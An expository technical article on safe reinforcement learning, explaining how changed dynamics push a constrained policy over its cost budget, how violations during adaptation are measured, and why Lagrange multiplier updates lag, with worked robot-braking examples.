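# Keeping safety constraints while a reinforcement-learning policy adapts to changed dynamics

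## Why a policy within its cost budget can exceed it when the dynamics change

Reinforcement learning trains a controller, called a policy, by trial and error. The policy takes the current state (for a robot, its joint angles, speed and distance to the nearest obstacle) and returns an action, or a probability for each possible action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward, and training adjusts the policy to collect more reward over time. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which measures harm such as a collision or a fall, and limits the total cost the policy may accumulate.

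An environment's dynamics determine which state each action leads to. For a robot, they depend on friction, mass, payload and motor strength. Training often takes place in a simulator that only approximates the real dynamics, or on one machine in one condition. The dynamics change if the floor gets wet, a gearbox wears, or the policy moves from the simulator to a real robot. The same actions then lead to different states, so a policy that stayed within its cost budget may exceed it even though its parameters have not changed.

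### The cost budget and the multiplier

The usual mathematical frame is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. It consists of states, actions, the probability p(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward, a cost, a distribution of starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks the weight of later steps. Write J_r(π) for the expected discounted sum of rewards under a policy π, and J_c(π) for the expected discounted sum of costs. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, state the problem in its standard form:

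maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Here d is the cost budget. Both expectations are over trajectories, which depend on the dynamics as well as the policy, so the policy alone does not determine whether it is within budget.

Many training methods fold the constraint into a single objective, the Lagrangian:

J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d)

The non-negative Lagrange multiplier λ converts excess cost into a penalty on reward. Training improves the policy on this penalised objective while raising λ when cost is over budget and lowering it when cost is under. At the solution, either λ is zero and the budget makes no difference to the best policy, or λ is positive and the policy's cost J_c(π) exactly equals the budget d. The second case is likely wherever speed or boldness earns reward, because a policy under budget could then earn more by incurring more cost. A well-optimised policy therefore tends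 to be right at its limit, where any increase in cost from changed dynamics puts it over. The change also makes λ out of date, because λ was fitted to the trade-off between cost and reward under the old dynamics and adjusts to the new one only with a lag.

A cost budget of this kind limits the average cost over runs. Suppose the budget allows 5 expected unsafe steps per run, and a policy has 100 unsafe steps in one run in twenty and none in the rest. The policy meets the budget exactly, but it would violate a state-wise constraint, which requires every visited state to be safe. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes the same distinction between cumulative constraints, which limit the sum or mean of a cost, and instantaneous constraints, which must hold at each time step. Some constraints fall between the two. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers a limit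 on cumulative cost that every run must meet, and *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers requiring a whole trajectory to stay inside a safe set with probability at least 1 − δ.

A suitable cost makes the budget imply that last, probabilistic demand, but the two are not equivalent. Let the cost be 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, without discounting. The probability of at least one unsafe step can't exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so a budget of d = δ is enough. It can also be much stricter than necessary. If every failure lasts 100 steps, a budget of 0.05 permits one failed run in 2,000, while the probabilistic demand with δ = 0.05 permits one in twenty. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) takes roughly this route, replacing the probability with a cumulative cost and then adding slack to preserve the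 safety level up to a chosen horizon. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) say the field is hard to survey partly because it has many formulations and little work relating them. Because the constraints differ, it helps to check which kind a safety result covers.

### A braking robot and its hidden friction

Many changes in dynamics can be described by a few physical quantities that the policy can't observe. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, model these with a hidden parameter φ, such as friction or gravity, that determines the transition function. Each value of φ gives a decision problem with the same states, actions, rewards and costs. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy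 Adaptation* (2026) similarly uses a family of CMDPs, one for each environment context. Safety depends on how the cost of the same policy varies across the family.

A wheeled robot might drive at 2 m/s and brake fully when an obstacle is 0.4 m ahead. On a flat floor with friction coefficient μ, it stops in a distance of v²/(2μg), where v is its speed and g is 9.81 m/s².

| Friction μ | Stopping distance from 2 m/s | Outcome with 0.4 m of clearance | Highest speed that still stops in 0.4 m |
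|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.25 m | stops with 0.15 m to spare | 2.51 m/s |
| 0.6 | 0.34 m | stops with 0.06 m to spare | 2.17 m/s |
| 0.51 | 0.40 m | stops at the obstacle | 2.00 m/s |
| 0.4 | 0.51 m | hits the obstacle at 0.93 m/s | 1.77 m/s |

The policy issues the same command in every row. At friction 0.8, the robot could have driven a quarter faster and still stopped in time, yet it collides at friction 0.4. If each collision has a cost of 1, the cost of a stop is 0 at any friction above 0.51 and 1 at any friction below. Because the cost stays at 0 until friction reaches that threshold, the costs recorded at 0.8 would not reveal the threshold, however many stops the robot made.

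A policy trained to meet its budget on average over a range of frictions can still exceed it on a particular floor. Suppose training draws μ uniformly from 0.4 to 0.8. The robot collides on the roughly 27% of draws below 0.51, so its expected cost per stop is 0.27, within the budget of 0.3. On a floor with friction 0.4, it collides at every stop.

Domain randomisation, the common practice of training across many simulated dynamics at once, constrains the average cost in this way. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) reports hardware tests on a small race car and the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, using policies that were trained with domain randomisation and did no further learning on the hardware. For both robots, the policies met the constraint in simulation but violated it by a wide margin in reality. There were only five trials for the car and ten for the Go1, and the policies served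 as a baseline for the method the paper proposes. But the Go1 result was the same with a different learning algorithm, so the choice of algorithm is unlikely to explain it.

A controller can adapt to changed dynamics by updating the policy's weights with further training on data from the new dynamics. It can also keep the weights fixed and give the policy an estimate of the hidden parameter as an extra input. A policy trained across many frictions can then brake earlier as soon as the estimate drops to 0.4. Kwon and colleagues use this second method and contrast it with meta-learning, which prepares a policy in advance for quick weight updates. If the estimate is out of date, a fixed policy brakes for the old friction, and under dynamics unlike any in its training even a correct estimate may not help. Weight updates can in principle produce behaviour that no fixed policy has learned, but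 they go through a series of partly adapted policies first, and if the data come from the robot's own trials, the robot has to run each of those policies to collect them.

### How far the cost can move

There is a general limit on how much a change in dynamics can alter the cost of an unchanged policy. It measures the change by total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any event. Let ε be the largest total variation distance between the old and new next-state distributions, over all states and actions. Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, use the following version for rewards and constraint signals whose size is at most 1:

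change in value ≤ Lε, with L = 1/(1 − γ) + 2γ/(1 − γ)²

The shift ε also covers changes in the reward, the constraint signal and the starting distribution. At γ = 0.99, the first term is 100 and the second is 19,800, so a shift of ε = 0.001 at each step permits a change of about 20, where the largest possible value is 100.

The second term contains a square because the horizon affects both the chance that the robot ends up somewhere different and the number of steps that may differ afterwards. A discount factor of 0.99 amounts to a horizon of about 100 steps. If the new dynamics send the robot somewhere different once in a thousand steps, the chance that this happens within the horizon is about a tenth. Everything after it may then differ as well, which gives a tenth of 100 steps, or 10. The bound is twice that because the constraint signal in this version ranges from −1 to 1. For a cost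 between 0 and 1, the same reasoning gives 9.9.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found the exact worst case, which is 9.0 for these numbers. The older derivation adds a new error at every step, even for trajectories that have already diverged. This makes little difference at ε = 0.001. At ε = 0.02, the older formula allows a change of up to 198, although the total can't exceed 100, and the exact formula gives 66.

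The exact bound is attained when the harm is permanent. For example, a legged robot walks forever at no cost under the old dynamics, but under the new ones it falls with probability 0.001 per step, never gets up, and incurs a cost of 1 on every later step. Its expected cost rises from 0 to 9.0. If the robot got up one step after each fall, the same shift in probability would raise the cost to only about 0.1. The bound is therefore about ninety times too high when the harm lasts only one step.

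The bound is also loose because ε is the maximum shift over all states and actions, including those the policy never visits. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, instead average the shift over the states and actions that the policy visits in simulation, as does the version of the lemma in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023). Averaging makes the shift much smaller for the braking robot, because on a flat floor friction affects the next state only while the robot accelerates, turns or brakes. But the bound is still too loose to use. Suppose the control step is 10 milliseconds and random disturbances to the speed have a standard deviation of 0.05 m/s per step. Halving the friction then shifts the next-state distribution by about 0.3 in total variation during braking. If braking takes up 5% of the discounted steps,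 the average shift is 0.015 and the bound is nearly 150, although the largest possible value is 100.

Part of the problem is that total variation ignores how far apart two outcomes are. Without noise, it treats next states a millimetre apart as completely different. The Wasserstein distance, which As and colleagues use instead, measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In their bound, the real cost is at most the average simulated cost plus a term proportional to this distance and to the steepness of the cost, meaning how fast expected future cost can rise as the state changes. This describes smooth costs better, but the difficulty returns in the braking example because the cost is steep near the edge, where one centimetre separates a cost of 0 from a cost of 1.

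A small test problem from Ni and Kamgarpour shows both the effect and the limits of the theory. A robot crosses a 7 × 7 grid to reach a goal. Entering an unsafe cell costs 10, and the budget is 1.5 at γ = 0.9. The hidden parameter is the noise level, which is the probability that a random move replaces the intended one. At low noise the best policy takes a short route between the unsafe cells, but at higher noise this route becomes too risky and the best policy follows the edge of the grid. Raising the noise level from 0.1 to 0.3 shifts the next-state distribution by up to 0.15. By Lobel and Parr's formula, the cost of an unchanged policy could then rise by as much as 57, nearly forty times the budget. This figure is a reason for caution, but it hardly predicts the actual cost. Sharper analysis won't help much, since *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator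 Learning* (2026) takes the tightness result to mean that improvement has to come from how a simulator learns. A robot in the field can also measure the new dynamics.

### Slater's condition

The discussion so far assumes a fixed policy. A different policy might meet the budget under the new dynamics, and most guarantees in the field assume that one can do so with some margin ξ > 0. This assumption, that there is a policy π with J_c(π) ≤ d − ξ, is known as Slater's condition.

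The size of the margin also matters, because a smaller margin allows a larger multiplier. Under Slater's condition, the best multiplier λ* is at most (J_r* − J_r(π))/ξ, where ξ is the margin, π is the policy with that margin, and J_r* is the best reward within budget. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, λ* is therefore at most 10 for a margin of 10, and at most 100 for a margin of 1. A small margin also makes learning slow. Ni and Kamgarpour prove that on hard families of tasks, the number of samples any algorithm needs to find a near-optimal policy within budget grows at least as fast as 1/ξ².

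A change in dynamics can use up this margin, since a policy with margin ξ may lose as much as Lε of it. The change can also leave no safe policy at all. Suppose the wheeled robot is parked on a 25-degree slope. Friction holds it as long as μ exceeds the tangent of the angle, which is 0.47. At μ = 0.8 it stays put, and at μ = 0.4 it slides downhill whatever its wheels do. If sliding counts as a violation, no adaptation method can help, however fast it is, and the remedy is to avoid parking the robot there.

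Simultaneous Slater's condition is a stronger version for a whole family of dynamics. It requires that a *single* policy exist with margin ξ under every member. Ni and Kamgarpour need it because their algorithm starts from such a policy and gradually moves away from it. In the braking example, driving at 1.7 m/s qualifies for all frictions from 0.4 to 0.8, with a stopping distance of at most 0.37 m. It no longer qualifies if the family includes an oily floor with friction 0.3, where the robot needs 0.49 m to stop. Assuming the condition therefore partly means assuming a limit on how bad the dynamics can get, and someone has to choose the range before the robot drives on the floor.

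### The stages of the adaptation period

The adaptation period lasts from the change in dynamics until the policy is back within budget and earns close to the best reward the new dynamics allow. Its five stages are the change, detection, inference, correction of the policy, and recovery.

The dynamics often change without any signal. While the braking robot moves at a steady 2 m/s, its next states are the same at friction 0.4 as at 0.8, so its sensor data are the same too. The robot can detect the change only when it first brakes and slows by 3.9 m/s² instead of 7.8. With a speed sensor accurate to 0.05 m/s, the difference would be clear after about 0.04 seconds. That is still too late, because the robot began to brake 0.4 m from the obstacle at a speed that needs 0.51 m to stop, and no braking command can then prevent the collision. Unless the robot can swerve, it could have avoided the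 collision only by driving more slowly beforehand or by braking earlier in open space, which would have revealed the lower friction.

After a change is detected, inference estimates what changed. Weak deceleration might mean a slippery floor, worn brakes or a downhill slope, and these call for different responses. The estimate is uncertain at first, so the controller may have to go slower than necessary. If the data are consistent with any friction coefficient between 0.4 and 0.6, the highest safe speed is between 1.77 and 2.17 m/s, and a controller that must not collide has to use the lower figure.

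How long correction takes depends on how the policy adapts. A fixed policy that receives the estimate as an input can change its behaviour at the next control step. Weight updates may need many episodes, and any policy that exceeds the budget during those episodes still violates the constraint, even if the final policy is within budget. Wendl and colleagues define safe exploration as requiring the policy in every learning episode to satisfy J_c ≤ d, while tolerating lost reward along the way.

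Recovery is the return of reward once the cost is back within budget. A robot that slows to 0.5 m/s on the slippery floor has stopped violating the constraint, but it is still adapting because it could safely move at 1.77 m/s. We shouldn't expect it to regain its old performance, since the best safe speed was 2.51 m/s when friction was 0.8.

The stages may not finish in order, because friction can change again while the policy is still correcting for the last change. This problem remains largely unsolved, even for methods with strong guarantees. Tangri and Calliess, for instance, certify a new policy using data that a safe older policy has collected. Their guarantee covers an unlimited sequence of policy replacements, but it assumes that the real dynamics stay fixed throughout. They leave changing dynamics to future work.

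## How violations during adaptation are counted

While a policy adapts, its cost changes from episode to episode, so researchers have to summarise a series of costs. Whether a run counts as safe can depend on which of the usual summaries they use. Suppose the budget d is 25 and the dynamics change just before the first of ten 1,000-step episodes. The first five episodes each have a cost of 45, and the last five each have a cost of 5.

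In the table, π_k is the policy in episode k, C_k is the cost of that episode, and [x]₊ is x if x is positive and 0 otherwise.

| Measure | Formula | Value in the example | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the final policy | J_c(π_K), where K is the last episode | 5 | every earlier policy |
| Cost rate | Σ C_k ÷ number of steps | 0.025 per step | the budget, and when the cost arose |
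| Signed cumulative violation | Σ (C_k − d) | 0 | any excess that later caution offsets |
| Positive violation | Σ [C_k − d]₊ | 100 | the size of the worst episode |
| Step-wise violation | Σ [c(s, a) − τ]₊ over all steps, with a threshold τ per step | depends on the cost of each step | harm that builds up from many steps below τ |
| Violation frequency | share of episodes with C_k > d | 50% | the size of each excess |
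| Time to safety | e − s, where s is the first episode over budget and e the first one back within it | 5 episodes | the size of the excess, and relapses |
| Safe exploration | J_c(π_k) ≤ d for every k | fails | how often and by how much policies exceed the budget |

### The final policy and the average step

The usual standard for a good algorithm is high expected reward and low expected cost at the end of training, as *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) notes. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) is a set of simulated robot tasks for comparing safe learning methods. It runs each final policy for 128 episodes and counts the policy as safe if the average cost is below 25. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) averages over the last 100 epochs, where an epoch is one round of collecting data and updating the policy. The example run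 would pass either test if it continued at a cost of 5.

Noise can decide whether a method passes. In the *CSPO* experiments, a method called APPO finished one navigation task at a cost of 24.97 and another at 25.2, and both 95% confidence intervals include the limit of 25. The method that Belouadah and colleagues propose passed five of the nine tasks narrowly, with costs between 23.4 and 24.5, so a small change in dynamics could push it over the limit.

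The cost rate is an average over the whole run, so a long period with few violations lowers it even if there were many violations early on. In the example, the rate is 0.025 per step, exactly what the budget allows. After another 90 episodes at a cost of 5 each, it would fall to 0.007, although the harm in the first five episodes would be the same.

Budgets are also hard to compare across papers. Tomilin and colleagues report undiscounted cost, while much of the theory uses discounted cost. A steady cost of 0.025 per step adds up to 25 over 1,000 steps without discounting, but to about 2.5 with γ = 0.99.

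### Excess with and without cancellation

Stradi, Chiefari and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints*, define two ways to add up excess cost. Signed cumulative violation sums J_c(π_k) − d over all episodes, so an episode below budget offsets one above it. Positive violation sums [J_c(π_k) − d]₊ instead, so an episode below budget counts as zero.

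A signed sum makes sense for a resource such as fuel, where using less in one week makes up for using too much in another, but it makes little sense for collisions. It would also let a supervisor that switches between controllers run one that exceeds the safety limit for a while and then cancel the excess by running a conservative one.

The strength of a guarantee depends on how violations are counted. Stradi and colleagues prove that their algorithm's positive violation grows at most with the square root of the number of episodes, up to logarithmic factors, when the constraint costs come from a fixed distribution. When the costs can change arbitrarily between episodes, their bound covers only the signed sum of violations. Both results assume fixed transition probabilities, so neither applies to a change in friction.

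Total positive violation doesn't distinguish many small violations from one large one. With a budget of 25, a total of 100 might come from a hundred episodes that each cost 26 or from a single episode that costs 125. Noise also inflates the total if researchers compute it from single episodes. Suppose a policy's episode costs are normally distributed with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 10. The policy is within budget, but each episode adds about 4 to the total on average, or about 400 over 100 episodes. Averaging the costs of 128 episodes before taking the excess would cut the error to about 0.35 per evaluation.

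### Step-wise violation

Even positive violation lets low-cost steps offset high-cost ones within an episode, because C_k is already a sum over steps. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (Xiong, Du and Huang, 2023) instead compares the cost of each state with a threshold τ and adds up only the excesses. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same sum but lets the cost depend on the action as well as the state.

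An episode can have step-wise violation without positive violation, or the reverse. With τ = 0.5, an episode with five collisions that cost 1 each is far below the budget of 25 but has a step-wise violation of 2.5. An episode that costs 0.045 at each of its 1,000 steps is 20 over budget but has no step-wise violation. The step-wise sum is therefore a better measure of collisions than of gradual harm such as motor wear.

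A violation can also be counted later than the mistake that caused it. Xiong and colleagues call a state potentially unsafe if every available action has some chance of leading towards an unsafe state. The braking robot is in such a state once it is too close to the obstacle to stop, but its step-wise violation stays at 0 until it collides.

Xiong and colleagues point out that no learner can keep this count at zero without prior knowledge of safe actions, so the aim is to make it grow slowly. For S states, A actions and K episodes of H steps, Zuo and colleagues prove a bound of order H√(SAK) + S²AH², again up to logarithmic factors. The average violation per episode therefore shrinks towards zero as K grows.

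This bound is too loose to be useful for a robot that has to adapt within 50 episodes. On a 7 × 7 grid with four actions and 20 steps per episode, the term S²AH² alone is about 3.8 million. If we ignore constants and logarithms, the bound stays above the largest possible total, an excess of 1 at every step, for nearly 200,000 episodes.

Two episodes with the same number of unsafe steps may also differ in how long the agent stays unsafe at a time. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) proposes measuring this with the expected maximum consecutive cost steps, the expected length of the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps. An episode with 20 unsafe steps scores 1 if they are all isolated and 20 if they are consecutive.

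### How often and for how long

Belouadah and colleagues designed *CSPO* to bring a policy back within budget sooner, and introduced three measures to test this: violation frequency, time to safety and reward preservation. They experimented on simulated tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection, with five training runs that differ only in their random seed.

They define violation frequency as the share of epochs in which the average cost exceeds the budget, but they start counting only after the first 30% of training. This is understandable when a policy learns from scratch, since early policies are poor whatever the method. In an adaptation run, the same rule would discard the episodes that matter most. Applying it to the example removes the first three episodes and lowers the frequency from 50% to 29%. If the policy had recovered by the fourth episode, the frequency would be 0.

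Time to safety is the number of epochs from the start of a violation until the policy is back within budget, and reward preservation measures how much return the policy keeps during recovery. Belouadah and colleagues compare violations by how strongly the cost responds to a small change in the policy's parameters. On three running tasks, *CSPO* recovered in 2.33 to 4.19 epochs where the response was weak and in 5.25 to 7.45 where it was strong. They attribute the slower recovery to caution, because a large correction could overshoot when the cost is so sensitive. Reward preservation stayed between 0.99 and 1.04.

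A short average time to safety can be misleading, because a policy that repeatedly crosses the budget can score better than one that recovers once and stays safe. If the ten episodes in the example alternated between 45 and 5, the positive violation would still be 100 and the frequency 50%. But each violation would last only one episode, so the average time to safety would drop from 5 to 1. A run that never recovers has no time to safety, so an average over completed recoveries leaves it out.

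"Violation rate" and "violation frequency" can refer to different quantities. *Safe Continuous-time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form* (2026) defines the violation rate as the share of 100 separate evaluation episodes with any violation of a state constraint. If every cost comes from such a violation, the last five episodes of the example have a violation rate of 100%, although their violation frequency under the budget is 0. The rate also excludes violations during training, since it is computed only from the evaluation episodes.

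*Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) counts violating episodes throughout training. On a car-racing task with a budget of 0, exploration always violates the constraint at first, so the paper also looks at the slope of the running total of violations. A flattening curve means violations are becoming rarer. The slope would also be useful after a change in dynamics, when even a good method may not be able to avoid the first few violations.

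### Every policy within budget

Even one policy that exceeds the safety budget violates the safe exploration requirement. The learner must meet this requirement before it knows the dynamics, so *DOPE* (2021) assumes a safe baseline policy is available from the start.

The size of a violation can depend on whether it is calculated from expected or observed cost. Ni and Kamgarpour, for instance, allow a mixture policy, which picks one of two policies at random before each episode and follows it to the end. Suppose the limit is 25 per episode, the first policy has a cost of 5, the second has a cost of 105, and the mixture picks the second 20% of the time. The mixture's expected cost is 25, so the violation calculated from expected cost is 0. But each episode that uses the second policy exceeds the limit by 80, so the average positive violation calculated from observed costs is 16 per episode.

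The violation count also depends on which policy collects the data. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026), the learner explores with a modified policy and limits the modification to keep the cost of data collection within budget. According to the paper, this control fails when the cost estimates are unreliable, especially early in training. A change in dynamics could make them unreliable again, and an evaluation of the unmodified policy would not count the resulting cost.

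### Violations during training in CRAX

The *CRAX* benchmark shows how much a final score can leave out. Tomilin and colleagues trained each method for 500 million steps with ten seeds and evaluated the policy along the way. If Ĉ(t) is the evaluated cost per episode after t steps of training, their cumulative violation between T₀ and T₁ is

CumViol = 1/(d(T₁ − T₀)) × ∫ [Ĉ(t) − d]₊ dt

This measure averages the positive violation over training and divides it by the budget. With a budget of 25, a value of 0.5 means the policy was over budget by an average of 12.5. The example run scores 0.4. Dividing by the length of training makes tasks comparable, but it brings back the dilution problem, because another 90 episodes at a cost of 5 would lower the score to 0.04.

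Tomilin and colleagues compared four methods on the easiest level of eight tasks. PPOLag and PPOPID adjust a Lagrange multiplier, P3O raises a penalty when the policy violates the constraint, and FOCOPS restricts how far each update can move the policy. They measured learning speed as the area under the reward curve, scaled by the best final reward on the task. P3O had the highest average, 0.59, against 0.51 for PPOLag and 0.48 for PPOPID. It also had the highest cumulative violation on every task except Point Circle, where the robot has to circle inside a boundary. No method exceeded the budget on two of the tasks, so the violation comparison covers only the other six.

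The clearest case is Humanoid Velocity, in which a simulated humanoid runs forward under a speed limit. All four methods met the budget at the end of training, but all except FOCOPS had exceeded it earlier. P3O's excess, averaged over training, was larger than the budget. FOCOPS barely learned the task, and a humanoid that hardly moves will not break a speed limit, so staying within the budget does not clearly make it the best method.

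A violation count therefore needs a measure of performance beside it. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* counts the training episodes that reach the goal and those that reach it without any violation, so a robot that stands still scores zero on both. The paper argues that these counts remain comparable when the environment changes, whereas reward may fall simply because the safe route is longer.

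### Changed dynamics and context episodes

*CRAX* and *CSPO* measure learning from scratch under fixed dynamics, and violations probably follow a different pattern after the dynamics change. A humanoid that can't walk yet can't exceed a speed limit, so in training from scratch, violations start only as it learns to move faster. A trained policy is already skilled and often close to its limit when the dynamics change, so its violations may be highest in the first episode after the change.

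In one transfer experiment, Tomilin and colleagues trained a policy without constraints and then continued training it with a safe learning method. On a reaching task for a robot arm, every method except FOCOPS was over budget after the transfer. In another experiment, they moved policies through increasingly difficult levels, such as ones with more hazards or a lower speed limit. These experiments test adaptation to new constraints and tasks, but not to a change in friction, mass or motor strength.

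Meta-learning papers test adaptation, but it isn't always clear which episodes they count. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (Li, Tang and Azizan, 2026) uses a context encoder to estimate the task from recent experience and a safety filter to replace risky actions. It reports almost no unsafe steps per test episode on two tasks with a simulated running robot. At test time, the agent first collects context and, once it has enough, can draw a new task estimate for the formal evaluation. The paper doesn't specify whether its count includes unsafe steps taken during this initial collection.

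The episode at which counting starts could change the result greatly. If a controller takes two episodes, at a cost of 45 each, to identify the new friction and then runs at 20, its positive violation totals 40 when counted from the first episode and 0 when counted from the third. The braking robot gets its context from the first hard stop, which is also when a collision is likely.

The tests by Li and colleagues also leave out part of the difficulty, because only the rewarded direction or speed differs between tasks. The physics and the speed limit stay the same, so the robot can tell whether it is going too fast without identifying the task.

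Ni and Kamgarpour, by contrast, require every policy in the test phase to be within budget, including those that run while the algorithm is still identifying the task. They note that an earlier method by Cho and Sun guarantees only that the adapted policy meets the constraint, so policies that run during adaptation may violate it.

### What to report about an adaptation run

A report on an adaptation run should contain at least the following:

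- The cost of every episode from the moment the dynamics change. The count should include the time before the controller detects the change, and any episodes it spends on gathering context or exploring. Positive violation is a good summary if the report also gives the length of the window, since a longer window dilutes any average.

- The peak, meaning the highest cost in any episode. It separates a hundred episodes at 26 from one at 125. For state-wise constraints, the worst single step matters as well.

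- The duration, as the time until the policy is back within budget for good. This avoids rewarding a policy that keeps crossing the limit. Runs that never recover should appear as such, and the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps shows how long the robot was in danger at a stretch.

- The spread over seeds, including the worst one. Tomilin and colleagues found that the 95% confidence interval around a final score extended about 40% of the mean to either side with three seeds and 22% with five. On two tasks, three seeds gave a narrower interval than 20 did, because the first three runs happened to agree. Li and colleagues used three.

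- The number of interventions by a safety filter. Two runs may both have no violations, although the filter replaced 3 actions in one and 3,000 in the other. In the run with 3,000, safety depends almost entirely on the filter, which may itself rely on a model of the old dynamics. Li and colleagues keep their filter switched on during testing but don't report how often it steps in.

- The reward over the same period, and the cost of the unadapted policy under the new dynamics. Without these, a reader can't tell whether the method adapted or merely stopped the robot, or whether the change was severe enough to require adaptation at all.

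## How the Lagrange multiplier lags behind a change in dynamics

The Lagrange multiplier λ is a price. At its correct value, it equals the extra reward that the best policy could earn from one more unit of cost budget. Suppose a change in dynamics raises this value from 1 to 3, because going fast now causes more collisions. A multiplier still at 1 makes cost too cheap, and training against the penalised objective keeps the policy over budget. After each round of data collection, the standard rule corrects the price:

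λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_c − d))

Here η is a step size, and the maximum stops λ from going below zero. Under this rule, λ can rise only while the measured cost is over budget, so some violation is unavoidable whenever the new dynamics require a larger λ.

### How much violation it takes to raise the multiplier

Suppose the budget is 25 and the policy's cost was exactly 25 before the change. After the change, suppose the policy responds to λ at once and its cost exceeds the budget by 10 for every unit that λ is below 3. Since λ is still 1, the cost jumps to 45. With η = 0.01, the first update raises λ to 1 + 0.01 × 20 = 1.2, which cuts the excess from 20 to 18. The second raises λ to 1.38 and cuts the excess to 16.2. Each update removes a tenth of the remaining excess, so it takes 29 updates for the excess to fall below 1. The excesses 20 + 18 + 16.2 + … add up to 200.

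That total doesn't depend on how the policy responds. While the clip at zero is inactive, each update changes λ by exactly η times the signed excess. Over N updates the intermediate values cancel:

λ_N − λ_0 = η Σ (J_c(π_k) − d)

Dividing by η gives the signed violation summed over updates:

Σ (J_c(π_k) − d) = (λ_N − λ_0)/η = (3 − 1)/0.01 = 200

If each collision adds 1 to the cost and each update uses one episode, the robot has 200 more collisions than its budget allows. If each update averages over ten episodes, the excess is 2,000. Positive violation, which ignores episodes under budget, is at least as large as the signed sum, and larger if the cost ever falls below the budget along the way.

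Clipping λ at 0 matters when the policy was below its budget under the old dynamics. The multiplier then starts at 0 and has to rise by 3, which takes 300 units. Without the clip, the rise would take longer, because a long safe period would have driven λ far below 0.

### Overshoot and delay

A larger step size reduces the total. In the example, the signed sum is 40 with η = 0.05, and the excess falls below 1 after five updates. But above η = 0.1 each correction overshoots, and at η = 0.2 the cost alternates between 45 and 5 forever.

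The safe range is narrower for a real policy, which needs many gradient steps to respond to a change in λ. Suppose that each update moves the cost only a tenth of the way towards the level that the current λ would eventually produce. With η = 0.01, λ passes 3 at the 13th update, when the cost is still 9 units over budget. The rule therefore keeps raising λ, to a peak of 3.55 at the 24th update, and the policy is then too cautious for a while. The signed sum is still 200, but the positive violation totals 265.

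Estimating the cost adds a further delay. If the controller averages the last 100 episodes, 20 episodes after the change it measures an excess of about 4 when the true excess is near 20. Using only the latest episode removes this delay but makes the multiplier noisier. With a standard deviation of 10 in the episode cost and η = 0.05, noise alone moves λ by about 0.5 per update.

### Proportional and derivative terms

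In control engineering, a rule that adds up past errors is called an integral controller. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, pointed out that the standard multiplier update is an integral controller, and that this explains its oscillations. It keeps raising λ until the cost is back at the budget, so the multiplier peaks about a quarter of a cycle after the cost does. They also noted that convergence proofs have relied on a multiplier that changes more slowly than the policy, which implies that many policies will exceed the budget before the penalty takes full effect.

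Their remedy is the PID controller, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms:

λ = max(0, K_P Δ + K_I I + K_D ∂)

- The proportional term uses the current excess, Δ = J_c − d. It raises the penalty at once when the cost jumps and withdraws it as the cost comes down, which damps the oscillation.

- The integral term uses the running total I of past excesses, clipped at zero. With K_P = K_D = 0 it is essentially the standard rule, and K_I plays the part of η.

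- The derivative term uses the rise in cost since the last update, ∂ = max(0, J_c − previous J_c). The clip means that it opposes increases in cost without slowing decreases. It can also act before the cost reaches the budget, which helps against a gradual drift. After one sudden jump it acts strongly for a single update.

The extra terms change the path of the cost, but K_I still determines the signed sum. Once the cost has settled at the budget, Δ and ∂ are both zero, so λ = K_I I. Moving λ from 1 to 3 then requires the running total I to grow by 2/K_I, whatever the other gains are, as long as the clip on I stays inactive. The table applies this to the example, with "slow" referring to the policy that closes a tenth of the gap per update.

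| Policy response | K_I | K_P | Highest λ | Updates until the excess first falls below 1 | Signed sum | Positive violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| immediate | 0.01 | 0 | 3.0 | 29 | 200 | 200 |
| immediate | 0.05 | 0 | 3.0 | 5 | 40 | 40 |
| slow | 0.01 | 0 | 3.55 | 22 | 200 | 265 |
| slow | 0.05 | 0 | 5.87 | 8 | 40 | 150 |
| slow | 0.01 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 31 | 200 | 200 |
| slow | 0.05 | 0.3 | 8.0 | 6 | 40 | 50 |

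With K_I = 0.01, the proportional term removes the overshoot and reduces positive violation to 200, but no lower. More importantly, it makes a larger K_I usable. With K_I = 0.05 alone, the slow policy drops under budget and then goes over again between the 22nd and 35th updates. With the proportional term, it goes under once and stays there, and positive violation falls from 150 to 50. The drawback is that the multiplier jumps to 8 right after the change, which may disrupt the policy. To limit this, Stooke and colleagues divide the penalised objective by 1 + λ, so that a large multiplier changes the balance between reward and cost without enlarging the gradient steps.

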